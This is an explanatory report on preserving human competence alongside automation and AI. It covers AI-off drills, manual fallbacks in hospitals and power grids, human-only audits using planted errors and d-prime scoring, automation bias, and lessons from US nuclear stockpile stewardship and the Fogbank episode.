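A rule that sets a minimum amount of practice has to count practice of the skill that people are likely to lose. Three landings are little evidence that a pilot can navigate without a map display. A rule that counted shifts would be easy to administer, but the dispatchers at the imaginary power utility could meet it by watching the software. A rule that counted hours spent balancing the network by hand would be more useful, though harder to meet.

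The right interval between practice sessions is uncertain. In research on physical procedures, people kept roughly 90 percent of their accuracy and 95 percent of their speed for each month without practice. At those rates, three months without practice would leave them with 73 percent of the accuracy and 86 percent of the speed they gained in training. An experienced dispatcher probably loses less. The utility could find out by having some dispatchers practise every month and others every three months, then comparing their results in the same simulator test. The FAA's advisers lacked this sort of evidence when they declined to recommend a quota.

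Tests matter because people can do the required practice and still perform badly. A test should include faults that the person has not rehearsed. The Inspector General's auditors cite a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and under less predictable conditions. The study found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. If the utility's dispatchers always rehearse the loss of the same power line, a good score may only show that they remember the answer.

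Supervised return makes sense for people who once had the skill, such as the utility's 55-year-old dispatcher, who might need only a few days beside a colleague in practice. RASG-PA quotes a 2011 master's thesis by Puentes in which pilots' flying skill returned to as much as 75 percent after five minutes of practice. That figure should not set the standard for a control room, because handling an aircraft is largely a physical skill, and people tend to retain physical skills better.

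A supervised return also requires a qualified supervisor. Pilots depend on check pilots, and reactor operators on colleagues with an active licence. If all the utility's dispatchers stopped practising in the same year, none of them could certify the first to return. The utility would have to hire an outsider who knows its network, if one exists, or rebuild the skill by trial and error. It should therefore stagger practice and treat the loss of its last few qualified supervisors as an emergency, even if the automation is working perfectly.

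### How to run a drill with the AI off

An organisation can use practice rules to check whether individuals are competent, and AI-off drills to check whether they can run the service as a team with the information and equipment they would still have without AI.

Some chemical plants already use AI. In a field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR, AI controlled part of a plant for 35 days. More often, AI recommends settings, predicts equipment failures or sorts alarms, while an ordinary control system runs the process. Separate safety systems can shut the equipment down within seconds without AI. Losing AI therefore need not cause an accident, but the operators may be unable to keep the plant running. One proposal would require a plant to prove that it can operate without AI for 24 to 72 hours, within agreed safety and quality limits.

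The plant first decides which events, or triggers, would make its staff stop trusting the AI. Some triggers are measurable, such as corrupted sensor data, or temperatures and pressures that start to swing after the AI changes a setting. Others depend on judgement, such as when an operator sees that the AI's recommendation conflicts with a gauge, or security staff suspect tampering. Writing triggers down in advance matters because an operator who has to argue for switching the AI off may wait too long.

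A drill should start with one of these triggers and test whether the staff recognise it. Managers can agree on the week with the people responsible for safety but keep the exact time from the crew. If the crew know that the AI will be switched off at ten o'clock on Tuesday, they will have the right documents open and the most experienced operator at the desk.

The operator at the controls needs authority to switch off the AI, or limit it to giving advice, without waiting for a specialist. The shift supervisor can then decide how long to keep it off and whether to shut down the process. Security staff investigate the fault, but under the proposal they cannot veto an urgent safety decision.

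A crew that loses its AI also has to work out what the plant is doing while the process is moving, whereas Bainbridge's manual operators came in early to do this. Before the drill, the plant should list what will disappear, such as the AI's recommended settings and alarm summary, and what will remain, such as the ordinary control screens and emergency stops. Staff must also put away general-purpose chatbots. Otherwise somebody may photograph an alarm list, ask a chatbot what it means, and pass the drill with AI help.

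The managers have to set a minimum service level before the drill, because afterwards they would be tempted to define success as whatever the crew achieved. Nobody should expect people to match the automated plant's output, so the managers might accept 60 percent of normal production, provided that the product meets its specification and no safety limit is breached. At the utility, the minimum might be uninterrupted power for hospitals and water pumping, with planned cuts elsewhere.

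**Duration.** A plant needs to measure how long its staff take to regain control and how long they can keep it. The proposal gives 30 minutes to reach stable manual operation as an example target. Testing how long staff can keep control takes much longer. A 72-hour drill covers six 12-hour shifts, so managers cannot staff it entirely with their best daytime crew. Operators also have to hand over to each other without an AI-written summary, and fatigue has time to build up.

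Drill observers should come from outside the crew and have no stake in a good result. They record when the crew noticed the trigger, who took control, how often anyone asked for the AI back, and which mistakes the crew corrected without help. They should not coach, but they need clear authority to stop the drill if it endangers anyone. Somebody must also be ready to restore automatic control.

The plant also sets the pass mark in advance, using criteria that observers can measure. For example, the crew must reach stable operation in 30 minutes, stay within every safety limit, and maintain the minimum service level through all six shifts. Turning the AI back on early to rescue the service counts as a fail, but it may still be the right decision. Managers should not punish the person who makes it, or crews will take risks to avoid failing.

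A drill is only useful if somebody fixes what went wrong and tests that part again. In an imagined exercise that accompanies the proposal, a distillation column has run with AI for three years. The crew expects to stabilise it within 15 to 30 minutes but takes considerably longer. Newer operators do not know the normal manual settings, and coordination with neighbouring units slows down because the AI used to handle it. Nobody has run this exercise at a real plant, so its timings are not evidence, but it illustrates how a single failure can need several repairs, such as a printed list of settings, extra practice for junior staff and a telephone routine between control rooms.

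At the end of a drill, the plant can bring the AI back as an adviser while the operators continue to control the process, before restoring full automation. Comparing the AI's recommendations with the operators' decisions may reveal faults in either.

A live drill carries its own risk, so an organisation should work up to a 72-hour drill on a working plant. It can talk through the exercise first, then use a simulator, and then switch off the AI in one unit while production is low. Similarly, US reactor rules let operators rehearse an emergency at the real control panel by discussing what they would do, without having to move the controls.

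### Hospitals that go back to paper

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations of working without their computers. When an electronic record system stops because of maintenance, a fault or a cyberattack, staff write orders on paper, consult printed or read-only copies of patients' records, and phone laboratory results to the ward. Once the system is restored, staff have to enter everything that happened while it was down.

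Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014), in *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity*, surveyed 50 US healthcare institutions about outages of their electronic health records. Nearly all had experienced at least one unplanned outage in the previous three years, and 70 percent had experienced one lasting more than eight hours. Three institutions reported that outages, planned or unplanned, had injured patients. A hospital that has only practised for an hour is therefore unpractised in a common type of outage, which lasts most of a shift or longer.

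*Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examines how the fallback fails. Of the 80,381 patient-safety event reports searched, 76 explicitly involved a record-system outage. Nearly half of these concerned laboratory orders and results. Many involved trouble identifying patients or passing on clinical information, tasks the computer normally handles.

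In 35 of the 76 reports, the hospital had no suitable outage procedure or the staff had not followed it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in 21. The reports cover only safety events, so these figures cannot show how often hospitals get through an outage without trouble. They do show that staff don't always follow a procedure when they have one, and that mistakes can still happen when they do.

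Hospital practice is a good guide to the logistics of an AI-off drill but leaves out much of the judgement. A paper form can replace the screen on which a doctor orders a blood test, but not the doctor's ability to find a small tumour on a scan. If a radiology department relies on AI to mark suspicious areas, its drill should include scans with known findings, which the radiologists read without AI. The hospital can then count what they miss and how many scans they finish, and decide whether it would have to postpone less urgent work.

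### Manual switching in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations. The dispatchers could not simply close the breakers again from their screens.

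The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The crews were reconnecting customers to a wider grid that was still running, which is much easier than restarting a dead one.

The companies lost ordinary remote control, not AI, and their crews did not have to take over decisions that had become too complex for people. They had enough staff who knew the substations, and a person standing beside the breakers could operate them. A utility that had replaced such equipment with devices that accept only digital commands could not have responded the same way, however skilled its crews. An AI-off drill should therefore include someone going to the equipment and operating it, with precautions to keep customers supplied.

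Manual work also continued after power was restored. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that more than two months after the attack, the control centres were still not fully operational and staff had to control breakers manually. A 72-hour drill would have tested the emergency response but not the months of travel, overtime and postponed maintenance that can follow. For some services, managers need a second plan for long periods of manual operation, with relief crews from neighbouring companies or a lower level of service that existing staff can sustain.

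### Fallbacks that exist only in a document

A manual fallback needs enough people available when the failure happens. Suppose that the imaginary utility's emergency plan calls for two people at each of 40 substations. The plan is clear and an auditor has approved it, but the utility employs only 22 field staff. Even if all of them can be reached and none are on holiday or need sleep, they can cover only 11 substations, leaving 29 with no one to carry out the plan.

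The shortage is easy to miss because each part of the plan can look reasonable on its own. The operations department may count an engineer as a substation operator, while the security department counts the same engineer as an investigator. A plan may name experts who have retired or moved to a firm that would be handling its own emergency. It may also assume that contractors will be available, although in a widespread AI failure all their customers would call at once.

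Staff who are present may still lack the authority or information to act. A hospital may keep its paper forms in a cupboard that only a day supervisor can unlock. A chemical plant may store its manual procedures on the network it has just disconnected. These faults are easy to fix, but staff have to try using the fallback to find them, because even a careful rereading of the plan would not reveal them.

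An organisation should describe its manual fallback by what its people have recently done, for example "A night crew ran the network for 12 hours at half its normal load in October." Somebody can check that claim and see the limit of the fallback, whereas "Operators can revert to manual control" could be true of a plant where nobody has tried it for ten years.

### The outages of September and November 2026

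In September 2026 several AI services went down at once. An organisation that plans to switch to a second AI service when its first fails may find that both depend on the same supplier, or that the second cannot handle all the first's customers. Switching vendors is worthwhile protection against a fault at one company, but it does not show that anyone can do the work without AI.

Failures that affected Microsoft's email and US flights in November 2026 gave the organisations involved an unplanned test of their alternatives. A firm could find out, for instance, whether staff knew how to reach customers without email, and an airline could find out how many passengers it could rebook when its usual arrangements broke down. Nobody has shown that AI caused the failures, so they are not evidence that AI has made these services less reliable.

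An outage provides useful evidence of whether people can work without AI only if somebody records the work they did during it. The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues could show that agents kept some of their improvement when the AI assistant was unavailable because the firm had data on their performance during those periods. If an AI service fails for two hours and staff postpone everything until it returns, customers may barely notice. Without a record of this, managers may assume that the staff coped, even though the outage didn't show whether they could have done the work.

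## Checking AI's work with people only

An AI-off drill can show that a crew can run a service, but it will not reveal faults in the software that takes over again afterwards. An organisation needs people who can examine the software itself to find those. A human-only red team usually tries to make the system fail, while a human-only audit methodically compares it with a specification or standard. Both are meant to produce evidence about the system without relying on the AI under examination or on another AI that resembles it.

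### What makes a check independent

Taking AI tools away from the reviewers is not enough because, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer and an AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Suppose the imaginary utility's equipment database overstates how much power a transformer can carry. The AI used the database to write an update, and a reviewer who checks the new setting against the same database wrongly confirms that it is safe. A reviewer who reads the rating off the metal plate on the transformer would catch the mistake.

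Tools can cause the same problem. A red team can use a debugger or a network simulator, but if AI wrote the simulator, someone has to test it separately first. Even a web search may put an AI-written summary above the results. The reviewers should not have worked on the update or seen what the AI reviewer concluded about it. They also need to report to someone who has no stake in the release date, because a manager who has promised the update by Friday can easily narrow what the team examines.

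The test used to evaluate a reviewer can depend on AI, just as the review itself can. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures how well AI tools find known defects in code. It used one Claude model to choose which defects were detectable and write the reference answers, and another as the main judge of the results. The paper acknowledges that the judge may favour phrasing similar to the other Claude model's, and that the selection may have excluded defects a human reviewer could catch.

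The evidence is mixed on whether an AI from a different company could provide the independent check instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21 percent of the time, against 3 percent for pairs of people, even though the three AI models came from different companies. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different result from the security company Echo, which had three companies' models search the same open-source software for flaws. The models had only one of the 121 potential issues in common, and 100 of the issues came from a single model.

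Echo's result is a good reason to use several models, but it doesn't show that they miss different kinds of flaws. If each model finds only a small share of the flaws, their lists will rarely match, even if all three always miss the same kind.

### Planting known errors

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so nobody knows how many a reviewer misses. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's ability to find and fix security flaws, therefore scores AI systems mainly by how many of their reports turn out to be correct. This measure can be misleading. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78 percent of one commercial tool's comments were useful, but it caught only 8.1 percent of the known defects. The best tools caught about a third.

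Planting errors solves the problem because the organisers know where the errors are. Software testers have used planted faults since at least the 1970s, and Gan and Gan adapt the idea to measure whether people can still check work without AI.

The organisers first decide what error reviewers must catch, by when, and what information reviewers would have if the AI checker were unavailable. The utility might choose, as the error, a changed safety setting that lets a transformer overload. Reviewers would have to catch it before the update goes live, using the code and the equipment records but not the AI's analysis.

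The organisers then collect updates that people have independently verified and plant errors of that kind in some of them. The reviewers must not have seen these updates before or know how many contain errors. The updates should also resemble the ones people would face without the checker. If the checker failed because the network had changed in ways it could not handle, the reviewers would be looking at unfamiliar updates, and a test on familiar ones would overstate how well they would do.

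The score has to count false alarms as well as misses, since a reviewer who rejects every update will catch every error. The organisers test people without the checker, people with it, and the checker alone. They should give each reviewer different cases with and without the checker, so that nobody recognises an error from the first round. If reviewers have to catch an error within an hour, the organisers also need to record how long each decision takes.

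The results apply only to the kinds of error that the organisers planted. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a 2026 paper on AI code review, a Claude model caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. When the bugs depended on domain knowledge that the code did not state, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong method for its field to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI raised a different concern and declared the function correct, because nothing in the code was visibly wrong. Human reviewers who don't know the field's convention would presumably miss the error too, so the utility should have experienced engineers choose which errors to plant.

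Planted-error tests can be very large. *Drishti* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in mobile networks, describes the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025. Seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86 percent of the planted vulnerabilities. A human-only team could not read that much code, so its test has to use a sample of the code.

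### Turning test scores into a measure of skill

A cautious reviewer flags more updates than a relaxed one, and so catches more errors and raises more false alarms, even if both are equally good at telling a bad update from a sound one. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates that ability from caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors a reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound updates the reviewer flags. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50 percent into 0, 5 percent into −1.645 and 91.1 percent into about 1.35. A reviewer who flags sound and faulty updates equally often has a d′ of zero, and d′ rises as the reviewer gets better at telling them apart.

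Gan and Gan work through a simulated organisation whose reviewers catch 50.0 percent of errors unaided and 91.1 percent with the checker, with 5 percent false alarms in both cases. Their unaided d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. With the checker, it is 2.99. If people and the checker contribute independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add up:

| Who checks | Errors caught at 5% false alarms | d′ | d′ squared |
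|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | about 80% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| People with the checker | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

People without the specialist training account for 0.25 of the 2.71, and the remaining 2.46 is expertise the organisation would have to maintain. With no change in skill, the same reviewers would catch 78.9 percent of errors unaided if they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. Any claim about how many errors people catch is therefore incomplete without the false-alarm rate.

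The test also needs enough cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′, the typical size of its sampling error, is about 0.25. The 95 percent range for the unaided reviewers' d′ would be roughly 1.2 to 2.1, which corresponds to catching 31 to 69 percent of errors at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Adding 300 sound cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, because false alarms are too rare to measure well in a small sample. Even the smaller test is large enough to distinguish this team from one that catches 90 percent of errors, but it is too small to detect the skill lost in a single period without practice.

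Testing the same few cases repeatedly does not solve this. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran AI review methods three times each on eight cases. One method found the planted defect in 18 of 24 runs and another in 9 of 24. The difference looked statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the p-value rose to 0.109 when Kwon accounted for the 24 runs covering only eight cases. Likewise, if ten of the utility's engineers review the same ten updates, their hundred reviews provide less evidence than reviews of a hundred separate updates would.

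A good test makes later reviews easier to interpret. Suppose one update in ten contains the specified error and the reviewers perform as in the example. If they flag an update, the chance that it contains the error rises from 10 to about 53 percent. If they pass it, the chance falls only to about 5.5 percent. The utility therefore has a strong reason to stop when a human-only team finds a fault, but a clean report is much weaker evidence that the update is safe.

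### Automation bias

People who work with an automated aid tend to rely on it too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem that the aid did not flag.

The effect can be large even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Other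 research has found omission errors, in which readers with a computer's help missed cancers they had spotted without it.

Effort is part of the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work. Polished explanations may not help. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that too much detail can overwhelm people and make them more likely to accept the AI's answer. Gan and Gan cite a review that found training and instructions had not prevented automation bias.

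Gan and Gan's test can expose the problem. In their example, the checker alone would catch about 80 percent of errors, and people alone would catch half. If people using the checker still caught only 80 percent, they would be adding nothing. They might be deferring to the checker, their evidence might overlap with the checker's, or the checker might report only a pass or fail when they need its confidence level.

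To find out which, the utility can look separately at the planted errors that the checker missed. If reviewers catch half of these when working alone but only a fifth after the checker has passed the update, the checker's approval is making them less careful. Repeating the checker-only test on recent updates can also show, before anyone notices a fault, that the checker has become less reliable.

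### What human audits have missed

People looking for flaws without AI now miss many that AI can find. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the Firefox browser's developers fixed around 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla's breakdown implies that AI found at least four in five overall. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20, although professional security researchers and automated testing tools had examined the browser for years.

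These figures show that years of serious human auditing had left hundreds of flaws in place, but they do not compare people with AI directly, because Mozilla did not give a human team the same time and money. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla says it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Expert time was the scarce resource, because a person has to read and reason through the code. Mozilla warns that this could change if AI-written software becomes too complex for people to understand.

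Other companies have had similar results. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview. Those firms more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. However, the study measured disclosures rather than discoveries, and the comparison firms still had weaker AI. Lbath and colleagues found that disclosures across all software more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe bugs at least a decade old became several times more common.

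Past human work still limited what the AI could do. Security researchers had shown Mozilla several ways to escape the part of Firefox that isolates websites from the rest of the computer. Mozilla's engineers changed the design to block the whole technique instead of fixing each escape separately. Mythos Preview tried the technique many times and failed. So a human red team can be valuable even if it finds few flaws, as long as engineers use what it finds to remove a general weakness.

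### Human and AI red teams on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents each had up to ten hours to find ways into a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each flaw by how serious and technically difficult it was. One version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Two of its 11 reports were false, whereas most of the professionals made no false reports. This version cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as a professional. Another version, which cost $18 an hour, came seventh.

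People and AI missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a web page with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble using the interface, reported some minor problems and moved on. But only ARTEMIS broke into an old server that modern browsers refused to open because its encryption was outdated. The people gave up when their browsers failed, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

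The study was too small for reliable statistical tests, and its ranking is probably out of date because it used 2025 models. Mosk notes that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, and that no model could solve any of them a year earlier. The people's results offer a more lasting lesson. Together they found 49 different valid flaws, but apart from two that most of them caught, nearly every flaw was found by only one or two people. With so little overlap, they probably missed many others. The utility would learn more from several people working separately than from one expert or a group that settles on a single approach.

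Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in scientific reviewing. Forty-five scientists rated individual criticisms on whether they were correct, important and well supported. On all three together, an AI reviewer scored 60.0 percent, against 48.2 percent for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no person had made. But the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, often because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's usual methods.

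### When reviewers should see the AI's findings

An organisation can keep AI out of a review entirely, use it throughout, or bring it in after people have recorded their own findings.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | How well people find faults without AI, and some faults that AI checkers passed | How many faults AI would have added |
| AI-assisted | How many faults people and AI find together | Whether people could have found them alone |
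| Human-only first, AI afterwards | What people found alone, what AI added, and how often its advice changed a correct answer | How people behave when they see the AI's answer first |

AI-assisted review is the best way to find as many flaws as possible. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), on security audits of blockchain-based financial programs, recommends that AI look for the easier flaws first so that human auditors can concentrate on those that depend on how a particular system works. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which searches major open-source projects for flaws, security engineers review every AI finding before it reaches the software's maintainers. These engineers get plenty of practice at judging whether a reported flaw is real, but little at noticing flaws that no AI has reported.

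If people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, the organisers can see how the AI changes it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested people from the US Military Academy and the general public in the same order, notes that its design measured only errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, the organisers also need cases in which the AI does not flag a planted error.

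Committing to an answer first also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But the pathologists' results show that it doesn't eliminate over-reliance, and reviewers may put in less effort if they know that AI will check their work afterwards. To address this, the utility could withhold the AI stage from some cases without telling reviewers which ones. It could run AI-assisted review on every update and put a random sample through human-only review first. Reviewers would keep practising on real work, and the utility would lose little of AI's ability to find flaws.

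Human-only reviewers also need to be paid for their time rather than for each flaw they find. Many software companies pay outside researchers a bounty for every valid report, and Mosk found that these bounties drew researchers away from code that AI had already searched. After Project Glasswing began, researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. This makes financial sense for them, but it leaves fewer people independently checking the software that companies rely most heavily on AI to check.

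## How the United States keeps nuclear weapons experts without nuclear tests

Drills, practice minimums and human-only reviews preserve a skill by having people do the work occasionally. US nuclear weapons designers lost that option in 1992, when the country stopped its underground nuclear tests. The government has since paid laboratories and factories to keep experts who can maintain, assess and rebuild weapons they are not allowed to set off.

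### What replaced the tests

Until 1992, the United States regularly replaced older warheads with newer designs, and each new design gave people practice at every step. Designers predicted how a weapon would behave, craftsmen built it, and a test explosion in Nevada showed whether the prediction was right. *Knowledge transfer* (Bartman, 2021) profiles one of the craftsmen, the metallurgist David Olivas, who led work at Los Alamos National Laboratory to make prototype plutonium cores for these tests.

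The end of nuclear testing led the United States to suspend work on new, untested weapon designs, according to *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The government decided instead to keep its existing weapons indefinitely, and in the defence act for fiscal year 1994 Congress ordered a programme of "stockpile stewardship" to make that possible. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the weapons programme.

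The stewardship law, now in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* chapter, requires the Department of Energy to keep the weapons safe and reliable without underground tests. It separately requires the department to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, from design to certification. Managers therefore cannot assume that maintaining the weapons will also maintain the expertise.

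Under stewardship, computer simulation does much of what the tests used to do. Scientists compare their models with data from old tests and from new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, many of which use very large lasers and X-ray machines. The law also requires the department to set clear criteria for judging whether these tools are good enough. Any organisation relying on an AI checker would have to judge whether the checker is good enough too.

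The experiments are partly for the scientists' benefit. Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues in the essay collection *From Stewardship to Transformation* (ed. Roberts, 2025) that difficult experiments test people's judgement and keep them humble. A designer who worked only with simulations could go for years without seeing a prediction fail.

Engineers and factory workers practise by refurbishing the weapons. Since 1996 the life-extension programme has replaced ageing parts so that a weapon can serve for another 20 to 30 years. Each project runs from a concept study through engineering and trial production to full production, so the staff go through most of the stages of developing a weapon, although they start from a design that others have already proved.

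Senior officials must assess each type of weapon every year and report to the President and Congress. The laboratories check each other's work, and the law requires that each have full access to all weapons data to do so. For example, Los Alamos designed the nuclear parts of the two weapons in GAO's audit, and Livermore reviewed them.

That review did not always change what happened. During the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, reviewers from Livermore and the Air Force recommended delaying production to run more tests, but they could not stop it. NNSA went ahead to meet its schedule and did further tests later. The Air Force officer responsible for day-to-day oversight didn't warn the service about the missing tests. Air Force officials said this was because the officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job.

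### Fogbank

Stewardship did not keep every skill. The best-known loss was the skill of making a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some US warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In the 1990s, Y-12 stopped production and dismantled the facilities, except for a pilot plant that had made test quantities. In 2000, NNSA began planning to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles, and needed Fogbank again.

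The Government Accountability Office found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish the W76 warhead. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to run it had retired or left. NNSA recognised this at the outset as one of the project's highest risks and made a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute in case both failed.

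NNSA carried out little of this plan on time. The factory was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, so the builders were out of practice as well. They underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff, argued with NNSA about which safety rules applied, and finished about a year late. The manager of the W76 project, who most needed the factory, had no authority over its construction.

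The pilot plant ran from 2000 until 2003, when NNSA moved the money to more urgent programmes. After work resumed in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, which they could have learned sooner if work had continued. NNSA had dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before, although it had itself warned in a review of an earlier refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Computer models were also not yet good enough to prove that a substitute would work, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through real nuclear tests.

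In March 2007 the final batches of new Fogbank turned out to be faulty. NNSA made the problem a top priority for its laboratories and factories, under the name "Code Blue", and revived the substitute. It still missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead, which it finished a year later.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the cause of the fault, drawing on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their material was purer than the original and had too little of an impurity that the warhead needed. The original makers' process had always left enough of it behind, so they had no reason to think about it and never wrote down that it mattered. The new team had to find out what the impurity did and then change the process to put it back.

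NNSA disputed GAO's account. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints answers in which the agency denied losing the recipe or forgetting how to make the material. The agency said it had run into the ordinary difficulties of starting any complex production line, made worse by the retirement of experienced staff. Both accounts can be largely true. NNSA may have had the recipe as a written procedure, but people who followed it carefully in a new factory made something that didn't work.

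### How long recovery took and what it cost

The first refurbished warhead was finished eight years after planning began, but NNSA spent much of that time building the factory. The relearning itself took about two years, which is what the original plan had allowed. The factory opened in about the spring of 2006, and NNSA dates successful production to the spring of 2008. GAO observes that the warhead's one-year delay almost exactly matched the factory's, so NNSA seems to have estimated the difficulty of relearning quite well but lost the time it had set aside because the factory opened late.

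Published figures for the cost differ, mostly because they count different things. GAO puts the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby. Some accounts count the substitute twice by adding its $23 million to the $69 million, for a total of $92 million. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* calls the $69 million "additional", which makes this mistake easy.

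The new factory is a separate cost. Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* cites a Knoxville newspaper that put it at $50 million and the *Washington Post*, which put it at $23 million. The *Post* probably confused the factory with the substitute, for which GAO also gives $23 million. If the factory cost $50 million and none of that is already counted in the overrun, the two total about $119 million. But NNSA would have needed a building that met modern safety rules even if everyone had remembered the process. The $22 million for production problems is the closest figure for the cost of the forgotten knowledge. Keeping Pantex ready for a year with nothing to assemble, including maintaining its technicians' skills, cost $24 million.

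### What written records leave out

Much of what weapons workers know is tacit knowledge, which they don't write down and often couldn't. Budil describes it as judgement, experience and intuition, and says the laboratories try to pass it on through mentoring, recorded interviews and case studies of past programmes. Design may depend on it less than manufacturing does. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, physicists new to the field produced a credible weapon design from public sources, but nobody asked them to build it.

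Fogbank also shows a limit to mentoring. Nobody had understood the impurity's role, so an expert could not have explained it in an interview. An expert who was still making the material might have noticed that the new batches were different. Similarly, AI-written control software at the imaginary power utility could depend on a slow sensor that nobody has listed as a requirement. If engineers rebuilt the system from its specification with faster sensors, it might fail.

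Good records are still worth keeping. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made nearly all the plutonium cores, or "pits", in the US stockpile between 1952 and 1989. It documented its work in far more detail than the makers of Fogbank did. After the plant closed, hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures went into a vault in Denver. *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes how a project manager scanned some of the reports around 2000 but had to leave most of the archive behind, and how Los Alamos revived the effort in 2019. By 2020, when the laboratory had orders to make pits again, staff could search about a quarter of the technical reports electronically.

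The archive once saved NNSA a $2.5 million test. Former Rocky Flats workers at Los Alamos remembered that the plant had already done the experiments, and staff found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes. If nobody had remembered, the laboratory might have paid for the test even though the archive already held the answer. Coggeshall judges that the archive helps fill the gap in knowledge but doesn't close it completely.

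Los Alamos therefore also brought back people who had worked at Rocky Flats. Bartman profiles five of them who were working at Los Alamos in 2021, 32 years after Rocky Flats stopped producing pits. Olivas had retired in 2006 and returned as a contractor, mainly to teach. Julie Geng joined Rocky Flats in 1991 and never saw it in full production. The laboratory thus had few people left with first-hand experience of full production, even among its veterans, and one of them retired in October 2021.

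In a 2025 opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hoagland credits Los Alamos with re-establishing a dormant manufacturing capability. Budil says pit production has restarted but must still expand significantly. NNSA aims to reach at least 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. The United States is still working to replace Rocky Flats, a large pit factory with a trained workforce, more than three decades after closing it.

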